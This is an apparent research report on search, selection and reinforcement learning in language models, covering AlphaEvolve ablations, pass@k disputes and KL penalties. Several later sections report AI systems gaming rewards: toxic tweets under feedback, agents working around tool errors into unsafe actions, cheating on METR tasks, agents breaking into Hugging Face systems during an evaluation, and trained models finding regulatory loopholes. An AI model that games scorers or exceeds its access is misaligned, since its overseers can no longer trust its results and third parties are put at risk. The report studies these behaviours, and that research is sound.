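Novikov and colleagues measured what each part of AlphaEvolve contributed by removing it and running the system again. They used matrix multiplication and the *kissing number* problem, which asks how many equal spheres can touch a central one. Without evolution, the model received the same starting program every time, much as in best-of-*n* sampling, and the system did significantly worse on both problems. A version with only a small model also did significantly worse in the matrix experiment. The loop and the model therefore both matter, but their contributions can't be cleanly separated, because a better model also makes each round of the loop more productive.

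Georgiev and colleagues compared an expensive model with one that cost 15 to 30 times less per token. On a fairly simple problem, the cheap model needed about twice as many calls to beat the published result, but still cost less overall. On Nikodym sets, a harder problem, the cheap model failed to find the most elaborate constructions, so the search missed the best solutions instead of only taking longer to reach them. They also found that adding a cheap model sometimes worked better than using only strong ones, perhaps because its ideas, though worse, were more varied.

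Later studies cast doubt on how much the evolutionary part contributes. Gideoni and colleagues compared the evolutionary system ShinkaEvolve with two simple methods on nine of AlphaEvolve's mathematical problems, using the same family of models and a budget of $20 per problem. Independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of them. The second method, which showed the model a random selection of earlier programs that had run successfully, whatever their scores, matched or beat it on six. They ran ShinkaEvolve only once per problem, so a few of these comparisons could easily change with repeated runs.

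The kissing number in 11 dimensions was an exception to this pattern of similar results. AlphaEvolve found an arrangement of 593 spheres, one more than the previous record, while both simple methods reached only 438 and ShinkaEvolve 402. AlphaEvolve probably had a much larger budget and more expert knowledge in its prompts. Gideoni and colleagues also note that a model's first answer to this problem usually doesn't extend known constructions, so one would expect repeated improvement to help.

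Reformulating the problem had a larger effect than changing the search method. On a problem in Fourier analysis where lower values are better, every method reached 0.3521. After the researchers rewrote the problem to allow more functions, every method reached 0.3482. The rewrite enlarged the support, adding solutions that no amount of selection within the old formulation could have found.

*LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (2026) used records of earlier runs and found that independent sampling can often match evolutionary search while using a fraction of the tokens. The design of the loop can still affect results. *CodeEvolve* (2025) reports that its system beat ShinkaEvolve and OpenEvolve, another open-source system, on six of nine problems with equal budgets.

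The criterion also influences the model less directly than it might seem. In *DeltaEvolve* (2026), researchers showed a model the best earlier programs without their scores, and it did about as well as when it could see them. They concluded that the model improves by imitating patterns in good examples, and that the scores matter mainly because they determine which examples it sees. This conclusion doesn't fit easily with the success of random examples in the study by Gideoni and colleagues, but the two studies used different systems and tasks.

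Some of the later gains don't need a language model. Pelleriti and colleagues took programs from the middle of mathematical runs and adjusted their numerical constants with a standard optimizer, using only 24 evaluations per program. In 13 of 15 comparisons, the adjusted program matched or beat the best program from the entire run. In the programming contests, higher scores were sometimes misleading, because two of the four systems overfitted the public tests on at least 30% of the problems that the researchers checked with hidden tests.

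The model's own expectations also limit the search. Kaashoek's MIT thesis, *Searching with Intuition* (2025), tested language models on text optimization tasks, some more intuitive than others. The models could improve a score even without a description of it, but their success depended partly on how well the objective matched their prior expectations. Kaashoek attributes the failures to an inability to take small steps towards a higher score, not to a poor search strategy. If a model rarely proposes a step in the right direction, selection has few improvements to accumulate, and the loop may stop far from the best solution in its support.

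### Side effects from feedback alone

Feedback can cause similar problems outside a system built for search. The Berkeley thesis *Understanding Misalignment in AI Agents* (Pan, 2026) describes *in-context reward hacking*, in which a language model acts, receives the results and adjusts its next action. Without further training, its performance on some measurable goal improves, but harmful side effects also grow.

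In one experiment, GPT-4 wrote tweets and revised them over several rounds to make them more engaging. The tweets became more engaging but also more toxic, mainly through angrier language. The effect grew with the number of rounds and was worse in larger Claude 3 models. It also appeared when four GPT-4 agents competed. Telling GPT-4 to avoid toxic tweets didn't stop the increase in toxicity, so an instruction like the one Google recommends for persistent rule-breaking may not always be enough.

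In another experiment, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 carried out tasks with simulated software tools, including a payment app. They often found ways around error messages, but the more errors they tried to get around, the more unsafe actions they took. All these models are now old, and newer ones may behave differently.

People write angry tweets all the time, often because they attract attention, so a model trained on human text can readily produce them. Each round also puts the previous tweets into the prompt, which can make an angrier tweet more likely before any selection takes place. The harm arose without a strange idea or thousands of samples. A test of only the model's first tweet would have missed most of it, so Pan recommends evaluating models over more rounds of feedback.

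## Reinforcement learning: when the criterion reshapes the generator

Reinforcement learning (RL) changes the language model's weights, unlike best-of-*n* sampling and AlphaEvolve's loop. It makes answers like the high-scoring ones more probable, and the next answers come from the adjusted model, so the generator drifts towards whatever the criterion rewards.

### What a weight update does

In one common method, *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), the model writes several answers to the same problem and a scorer rates them. The update makes answers that scored above the group's average more probable and those below it less probable. If all the answers get the same score, the model learns nothing from that group.

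Suppose for simplicity that an update could take every possible answer into account, and that it multiplied the probability of answer *x* by exp(η*r*(*x*)) before rescaling, where *r* is the reward and η the size of the update. After *T* updates,

$$p_T(x)\propto p_0(x)\,e^{\eta T r(x)}$$

This is the selection formula with λ = η*T, so more training would have the same effect as stronger selection. But a real update depends on the few answers the model wrote, which matters a great deal when good answers are rare. Suppose the correct answer to a problem has a probability of one in 1,000, the model writes eight answers at a time, and the odds of the correct answer double whenever a group contains it. The first success takes about 125 groups on average. The next takes about half as long, because the answer is twice as likely. After about 256 groups, the model gives the correct answer half the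 time. Best-of-8 sampling from the original model would still include the correct answer only once in 125 searches.

The same weights produce all of a model's answers, so an update made for one problem can also change the answers to others. Both good methods of proof and tricks for fooling the scorer can spread this way.

### How far the KL penalty restrains a model

A KL penalty of strength β discourages a model from drifting from its starting point. The forum post *How load bearing is KL divergence from a known good base* (May 2025) asks how much protection this gives. It quotes the burning-building story and says that such failures were common in the game-playing programs of the 2010s but are uncommon in language models. The reason might be scale, training on human text, or the objectives that developers now use in RL.

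The post reviews those objectives from 1992 onwards and finds a trend towards keeping each update small, measured by how much the probabilities of actions change. It suggests that a model trained this way would be unlikely to blow up a building to get someone out, unless similar strategies had already worked for it. This fits the example of the rare answer, since reward can't reinforce an explosion until the model has tried one.

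Small updates can still add up to a large change. *Proximal policy optimization* (PPO), a method from 2017, removes the incentive to change a token's probability by more than a set proportion in one update. If that proportion is 20%, a token could become a million times as likely after 76 updates. Limiting the total change requires comparing the model with a fixed one, as the KL penalty does.

Current practice varies. According to RLHF Book's *Lecture 10*, an early system from 2019 adjusted β automatically, raising it when the model had moved further than a target distance and lowering it when the model had moved less. The modern version of TRL, a library for training language models, no longer includes such a controller. Open-instruct, another training codebase, uses a constant β of 0.05. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues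 (2025) compared six RL algorithms and removed the penalty from all of them to avoid constraining what the model learned, following the earlier projects DAPO and Oat-Zero. These are all open projects, so we can't infer from them what the largest AI companies do.

Even where developers keep the penalty, it may not restrain the behaviour that matters most. According to a reply to the post, the penalty works mostly at the level of sentences, so it stops the model from producing gibberish but not from writing "long beautiful paragraphs" that lead naturally to an egregious exploit.

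A KL penalty with β = 0.05 does far more to keep a model's wording humanlike than to keep its plan humanlike. Suppose a model cheats on a programming task once in 1,000 attempts and otherwise fails, and the scorer gives 1 for cheating and 0 for failure. If training makes it cheat every time but leaves its writing otherwise unchanged, the distribution moves by ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats. The penalty is then only 0.35, so cheating every time still gives a higher net reward. This would hold even if the model had originally cheated only once in 100 million attempts, because the penalty would be 0.92. If training instead made a 2,000-token answer slightly garbled, at one extra nat per token, the penalty would be 100.

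The post describes a related problem. The objectives limit how much the probabilities of actions change, but people care about how much outcomes change, and a small change in what a model writes can have large consequences.

Even without the penalty, the original model partly constrains what RL can produce. RL learns from the model's own outputs, so it mostly changes how often the model does things it already does. Training on text from another source can change a model much more, since that text may include things the model would almost never have written. Researchers have long disputed how closely RL stays within the model's existing abilities.

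### Many attempts at the same problem

The dispute concerns *RL with verifiable rewards*, in which a program checks each answer, for example by comparing it with a known solution. Researchers measure the results with *pass@k*, the share of problems for which at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. If a model solves a problem with probability *p* per attempt, its chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>.

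Training can raise a model's accuracy on a single attempt (pass@1) while lowering the chance that at least one of 256 attempts succeeds (pass@256). Suppose a model solves one problem half the time and another 2% of the time, and training changes these rates to 90% and 0.01%. Average pass@1 rises from 26% to 45%. But with 256 attempts per problem, the original model nearly always solves both, while the trained model has about a 3% chance of solving the harder one.

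Yue and colleagues found this pattern in real models. They used the same prompts to compare base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with versions that other researchers had trained by RL on mathematics. On six sets of math problems, the trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them when *k* reached the tens or hundreds. On one set, Minerva, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems at *k* = 128. Results were similar for programming and for problems with pictures.

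To check whether the base model did well at large *k* by guessing, Yue and colleagues read its reasoning on the 25 problems in one set that it solved less than 5% of the time. For 24 of them, at least one answer had correct reasoning. On a harder competition, the base model could solve nearly all the problems that the trained model could. They concluded that RL had made the model better at finding solutions it could already produce, without adding fundamentally new ones.

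They also followed a model through training. Its pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while its pass@256 fell. Adding a KL penalty (β = 0.001) to keep the model closer to the original left pass@1 about the same but made pass@128 much lower, so in this experiment the penalty did not preserve the range of problems the original could solve. *Distillation*, in which a model learns from answers written by a stronger one, raised performance at every *k* they tested.

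The best-known evidence on the other side comes from ProRL, which trained a model of 1.5 billion parameters with RL for an unusually long time. Its developers reported gains beyond the base model, and the gains were largest where the base model was weak. *The Invisible Leash* tested ProRL models independently. One version solved 48 questions that the base model never solved within the attempts allowed, 39 of them outside mathematics. On a puzzle about counting legs, it scored 28% with one attempt, against 4% for the base model, but with 1,024 attempts it scored 30% and the base model scored 40%. On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, an earlier version solved 83.3% of the problems in 8,192 attempts, against 93.3% for the base model.

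The AIME has 30 problems, so that last difference is three problems. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that RL raised the pass@1 of a 14-billion-parameter model by 2.1 percentage points and lowered its pass@64 from 0.667 to 0.633, and it concludes that RL "does not expand". On a 30-problem test, that drop would be one problem.

### Which crossovers are real

Chen Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, asks whether such differences are larger than chance would produce. He counts a crossover as real only if there is good evidence that the trained model leads at some smaller *k* and trails at some larger one. He tested nine public models, including four that Yue and colleagues had used, with the usual limits on answer length. Only one passed, narrowly, and none passed after he corrected for testing so many models. The tests could still have missed real losses. In one of these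 comparisons, the test had only about a 21% chance of detecting a loss of the size he estimated, even with 1,000 problems and 256 attempts at each.

The limit on answer length also affected the results. Base models tend to write longer answers, and an answer that is cut off counts as wrong. With a limit of about 8,000 tokens, one base model ran out of space in 30.6% of attempts and its trained version in 12.2%. The trained version stayed ahead at every *k*. When Chen Yang raised the limit to 32,000 tokens, the base model ran out of space in 5.6% of attempts, and a statistically supported crossover appeared on the same problems.

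He then tested four trained models at the higher limit on 1,060 new competition problems. The table shows how far each was ahead of its base model, in percentage points:

| Trained model | Lead with 1 attempt | Lead with 128 attempts | Crossover supported? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR, 1.5 billion parameters | 7.6 | −2.0 | Yes |
| ProRL, 1.5 billion | 11.4 | −2.1 | Yes |
| AceReason, 7 billion | 5.3 | 0.8 | No |
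| Skywork-OR1, 7 billion | 3.7 | −0.1 | No |

The losses are therefore small and occur only in some models. Hard problems became easier on average, but the trained model never solved 2% to 3% of the problems that the base model could solve. For example, the base model solved each of two AIME problems in 14 of 128 attempts. After ProRL's training, the model solved one in 105 of 128 attempts and the other in none.

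When a problem became unsolvable in this way, the model usually settled on one wrong answer, often the base model's most common mistake. Chen Yang started the trained model with up to 4,096 tokens of the base model's correct reasoning, but in most cases it still got the problem wrong.

The selection formula wouldn't predict these losses. With a pass-or-fail reward, the ideal KL-penalized result multiplies the odds of success on every problem by e<sup>1/β</sup>, so no problem gets harder. The losses must come from how real training departs from that ideal. It learns from small groups of answers and uses the same weights for every problem. If a correct answer is rare, many groups won't contain it, and updates made for other problems may make a wrong answer more likely.

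Chen Yang also trained his own models from a single 1.5-billion-parameter base model. On 3,000 new problems, all four versions trained with GRPO fell behind the base model at about 200 attempts and were still behind at 4,096. A version trained to imitate worked solutions stayed ahead throughout. This agrees with what Yue and colleagues found for distillation, and it suggests that the limit comes from training a model only on its own answers.

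### What the gains consist of

In *What Outcome RL Buys*, Shan Yang (2026) compared 20 trained models, of up to 32 billion parameters, with the models they started from, and divided each gain in single-attempt accuracy into three parts. *Finishing* is answering before the token limit. *Reliability* is being right more often once finished. *Reach*, which has a narrower sense here than elsewhere in this report, is solving problems that the other model got wrong in all eight of its finished attempts. To allow for luck, he subtracted the problems that only the original model solved.

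With limits of about 4,000 or 8,000 tokens, finishing the answer accounted for 82% of the change. Given enough tokens, the original models closed most of the gap with the trained models without any training. When the original models already had room to finish, most of the gain from training came from reliability. Reach added at most 2.1 percentage points on any of the four sets of physics and mathematics problems. Of 144 physics problems that only a trained model had solved, five held up as new solutions when the models were sampled again or their answers were read.

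He also checked whether the trained model's solutions contained new ideas. He drew 40 problems that the original model had solved in one to four of eight attempts and on which the trained model did better. One language model identified the step that made the trained model's answer right, and another searched for that step in the original model's answers. In 12 cases the two answers differed only in form or grading. The other 28 yielded 26 decisive steps, all of which the original model had written at least once. In 17 cases the step appeared even in its wrong answers, which failed to carry it through.

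This is strong evidence that RL mostly makes these models use their existing ideas more consistently. The evidence is weaker for models with little relevant training, because all 20 started from models that could already reason at length. Most of the physics problems were also limited to ones that a similar model could solve at least occasionally, but a harder set without that restriction gave much the same result.

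### Cases where training goes further

*AuXSpec* (2026) reports that RL clearly expanded the range of problems a model could solve in a more specialized task, writing formal specifications of what a program should do. The starting model had already learned from examples of the task. After RL, the model solved 96.3% of about 300 problems, whereas the starting model solved 85.7% with 256 attempts. The trained model solved 33 problems that the starting model did not, and missed one that the starting model solved. The gap was still narrowing when the test stopped, so the starting model might have solved some of the 33 with more attempts.

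*KARL* (2026) trained an agent to search for information. After three rounds of training, the agent's best score in two attempts exceeded the base model's best in 16. *KARL* presents this as evidence of new abilities, but 16 attempts are too few to support that conclusion, because in the studies of mathematics, base models often overtook trained ones only after many more attempts.

*RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) used artificial programming problems that the base model never solved within the attempts allowed. A pass-or-fail reward taught the model nothing, because every answer failed. When the researchers first gave credit for partial progress and only later switched to pass-or-fail, the model improved slowly for a long time and then suddenly became almost perfect. Changing the criterion in this way let selection accumulate small improvements, much as it does in an evolutionary loop.

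*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that RL can build new abilities by improving simpler ones and combining them. Suppose a solution takes ten steps and the model gets each one right 10% of the time. It will complete the solution about once in ten billion attempts. If practice on easier problems raises each step to 90%, it will succeed 35% of the time. This looks like sharpening, because training only made existing steps more likely, but the model now often completes a solution that was practically out of reach before.

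Training extends a model's reach without changing its support, so the dispute is partly about what counts as new. Longer training may also have different effects from shorter training. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) argues that RL first concentrates on answers the model already favours, which can narrow its range, and that prolonged training then encourages exploration and widens it. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) likewise describes RL as changing how often a model uses each reasoning strategy, and proves that coverage can expand under some conditions and contract under others.

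For mathematics, the evidence so far suggests that reinforcement learning mainly sharpens the model's existing abilities and modestly expands its reach. The expansion is larger where the starting model is weak and the criterion rewards intermediate steps. None of these comparisons covers the most capable commercial models.

### Legibility and cheating

A model can keep using familiar mathematical steps and still stop writing like a person. An early example is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained by RL directly from a pretrained model, without first giving it examples of good reasoning. According to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), the model checked and reconsidered its own work, but its text was less readable and mixed languages. To correct these problems, DeepSeek added examples and further training for the model's successor, DeepSeek-R1.

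One of the corrections was a reward for keeping to a single language. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) quotes DeepSeek's report that this caused "a slight degradation in the model's performance" but made the text more readable. The earlier criterion rewarded mainly correct answers, so it gave the model no reason to stay readable. Mixing languages is only a mild departure from human writing, since bilingual people do it too, but it shows that RL can weaken a human habit when nothing in the reward reinforces it.

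Cheating is a more serious departure from what developers want. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026 METR found that the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended on whether METR counted runs in which the model cheated as successes or failures. This choice would make little difference if a model rarely cheated.

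In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR judged in August that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the scorer worked, not to steal the answers. The incident alone doesn't show that RL caused this focus on the scorer, though training that rewards high scores would reinforce it whenever it raised the score.

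### Loopholes in simulated institutions

Experiments can compare training with search more directly. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) built 72 simulated environments in which a model proposes strategies under a set of rules. Of these, 32 recreate real regulations as they stood before known loopholes were closed, 20 contain invented loopholes, and 20 move those invented loopholes into fictional worlds.

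The model sees the rules and how its results will be scored, but nobody asks it to look for loopholes. A second language model works out what each strategy would lead to and scores it. Whenever a strategy exploits a loophole, the system writes a patch against it and adds the patch to the rules for the next round. Liu and colleagues compared RL with three methods that leave the weights alone and use the same number of attempts. The table shows what percentage of the known loopholes each method found:

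| Method | Real regulations | Invented loopholes | Fictional worlds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-*n* | 53.8% | 44.2% | 60.6% |
| Repeated prompting with patches | 42.8% | 46.5% | 50.9% |
| Evolutionary search | 53.4% | 52.4% | 59.5% |
| RL | 61.3% | 52.0% | 52.1% |

RL did best on the real regulations, but not on the other two sets. Liu and colleagues think this is because real regulations have many interacting weaknesses, so a model that keeps adapting can find more after the early ones are closed, while an invented loophole is easier to exhaust.

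The model's ability to find loopholes also carried over to rules it hadn't trained on. A model trained only on the real regulations found more loopholes in the other two sets than models trained directly on those sets, with a lead of more than 15 percentage points at its best point in training. Choosing that point makes the effect look larger, but the result fits the idea that weight updates change how a model approaches problems in general.

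The patches often forbade only the particular wording or action that had earned the reward. They left the underlying mechanism in place, and later strategies kept using it while sounding more compliant. When the researchers extended five runs from 10 to 100 rounds, scores usually peaked early, but the number of loopholes discovered kept growing. The man in the wheelchair had the same difficulty with his patches.

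Liu and colleagues multiplied the penalties in the scoring rules by up to 20, which delayed the first successful loophole but had little effect on how many the model eventually found. They also tried several restraints on training in three of the environments. Without any restraint, the model found 70% of the known loopholes. Making its outputs less varied reduced this to 57%, the best result of any restraint, while a KL penalty changed the share only slightly. One would expect such a small change if the exploits are fluent, ordinary-sounding plans, which a KL penalty hardly discourages.

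These are simulations, and language models did both the scoring and the matching of strategies to loopholes. In a check of 100 matches, the model and people agreed on 93. The study is better evidence about how exploits develop under training than about how much damage they would do in a real institution.

### Are the exploits still human ones?

On one interpretation of this evidence, human ideas still dominate trained models, and the exploits they produce are ones people had already devised. The strategies in the regulation study often sound familiar. One plan for cheap air travel uses *hidden-city ticketing*, which means booking a flight to a further destination and getting off at the stopover. Under the plan, the traveller takes only carry-on luggage, since checked bags would go on to the final airport, and leaves frequent-flyer accounts off the booking so that the airline is less likely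 to notice. The plan matched nine of the ten loopholes on the researchers' list, all of which travellers had already thought of.

Best-of-*n* sampling also found more than half of the loopholes in the real regulations without any training, which suggests that the original model could already produce most of what RL found. Liu and colleagues collected these cases from news reports, forums and policy documents, so the model may well have read about some of the loopholes during pretraining. Shan Yang's search for new steps in physics solutions also supports the view that RL mostly finds what the original model could already produce.

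The other interpretation is that pretraining restrains a model only while nothing in its later training works against it, and that this restraint is weakening. Developers of some open projects have weakened or dropped the KL penalty. RL made DeepSeek-R1-Zero's output harder to read, and it can help a model find solutions that its base model doesn't find in hundreds of attempts. Testing for loopholes that people have already closed also makes exploits look human, because such a test mostly detects human ones. In the regulation study, 12.8% of RL's distinct strategies for the real rules matched no known loophole, as did about a third of those for the other two sets of rules. These strategies may not be inhuman, or even workable, but an unfamiliar exploit would be among them.

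Even if RL mainly makes existing behaviour more frequent, as the sharpening results suggest, it can turn a trick that one person in 10,000 would try into the model's usual response. A generator that produced such a trick every time would not be humanlike, even though the trick itself would be recognizably human. The guarantees for quantilizers and for small best-of-*n* searches would therefore have to be based on the trained model's frequencies, not the original model's.

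As with AlphaEvolve, it would help to know how often the original model proposes the exploits that its trained version uses. If they turned up within a few thousand samples, that would support the view that training amplifies human tricks. If some never turned up and experts didn't recognize them either, that would suggest the trained model had moved beyond human tricks. Liu and colleagues' main runs lasted only ten rounds, too few to show what happens after much longer training.
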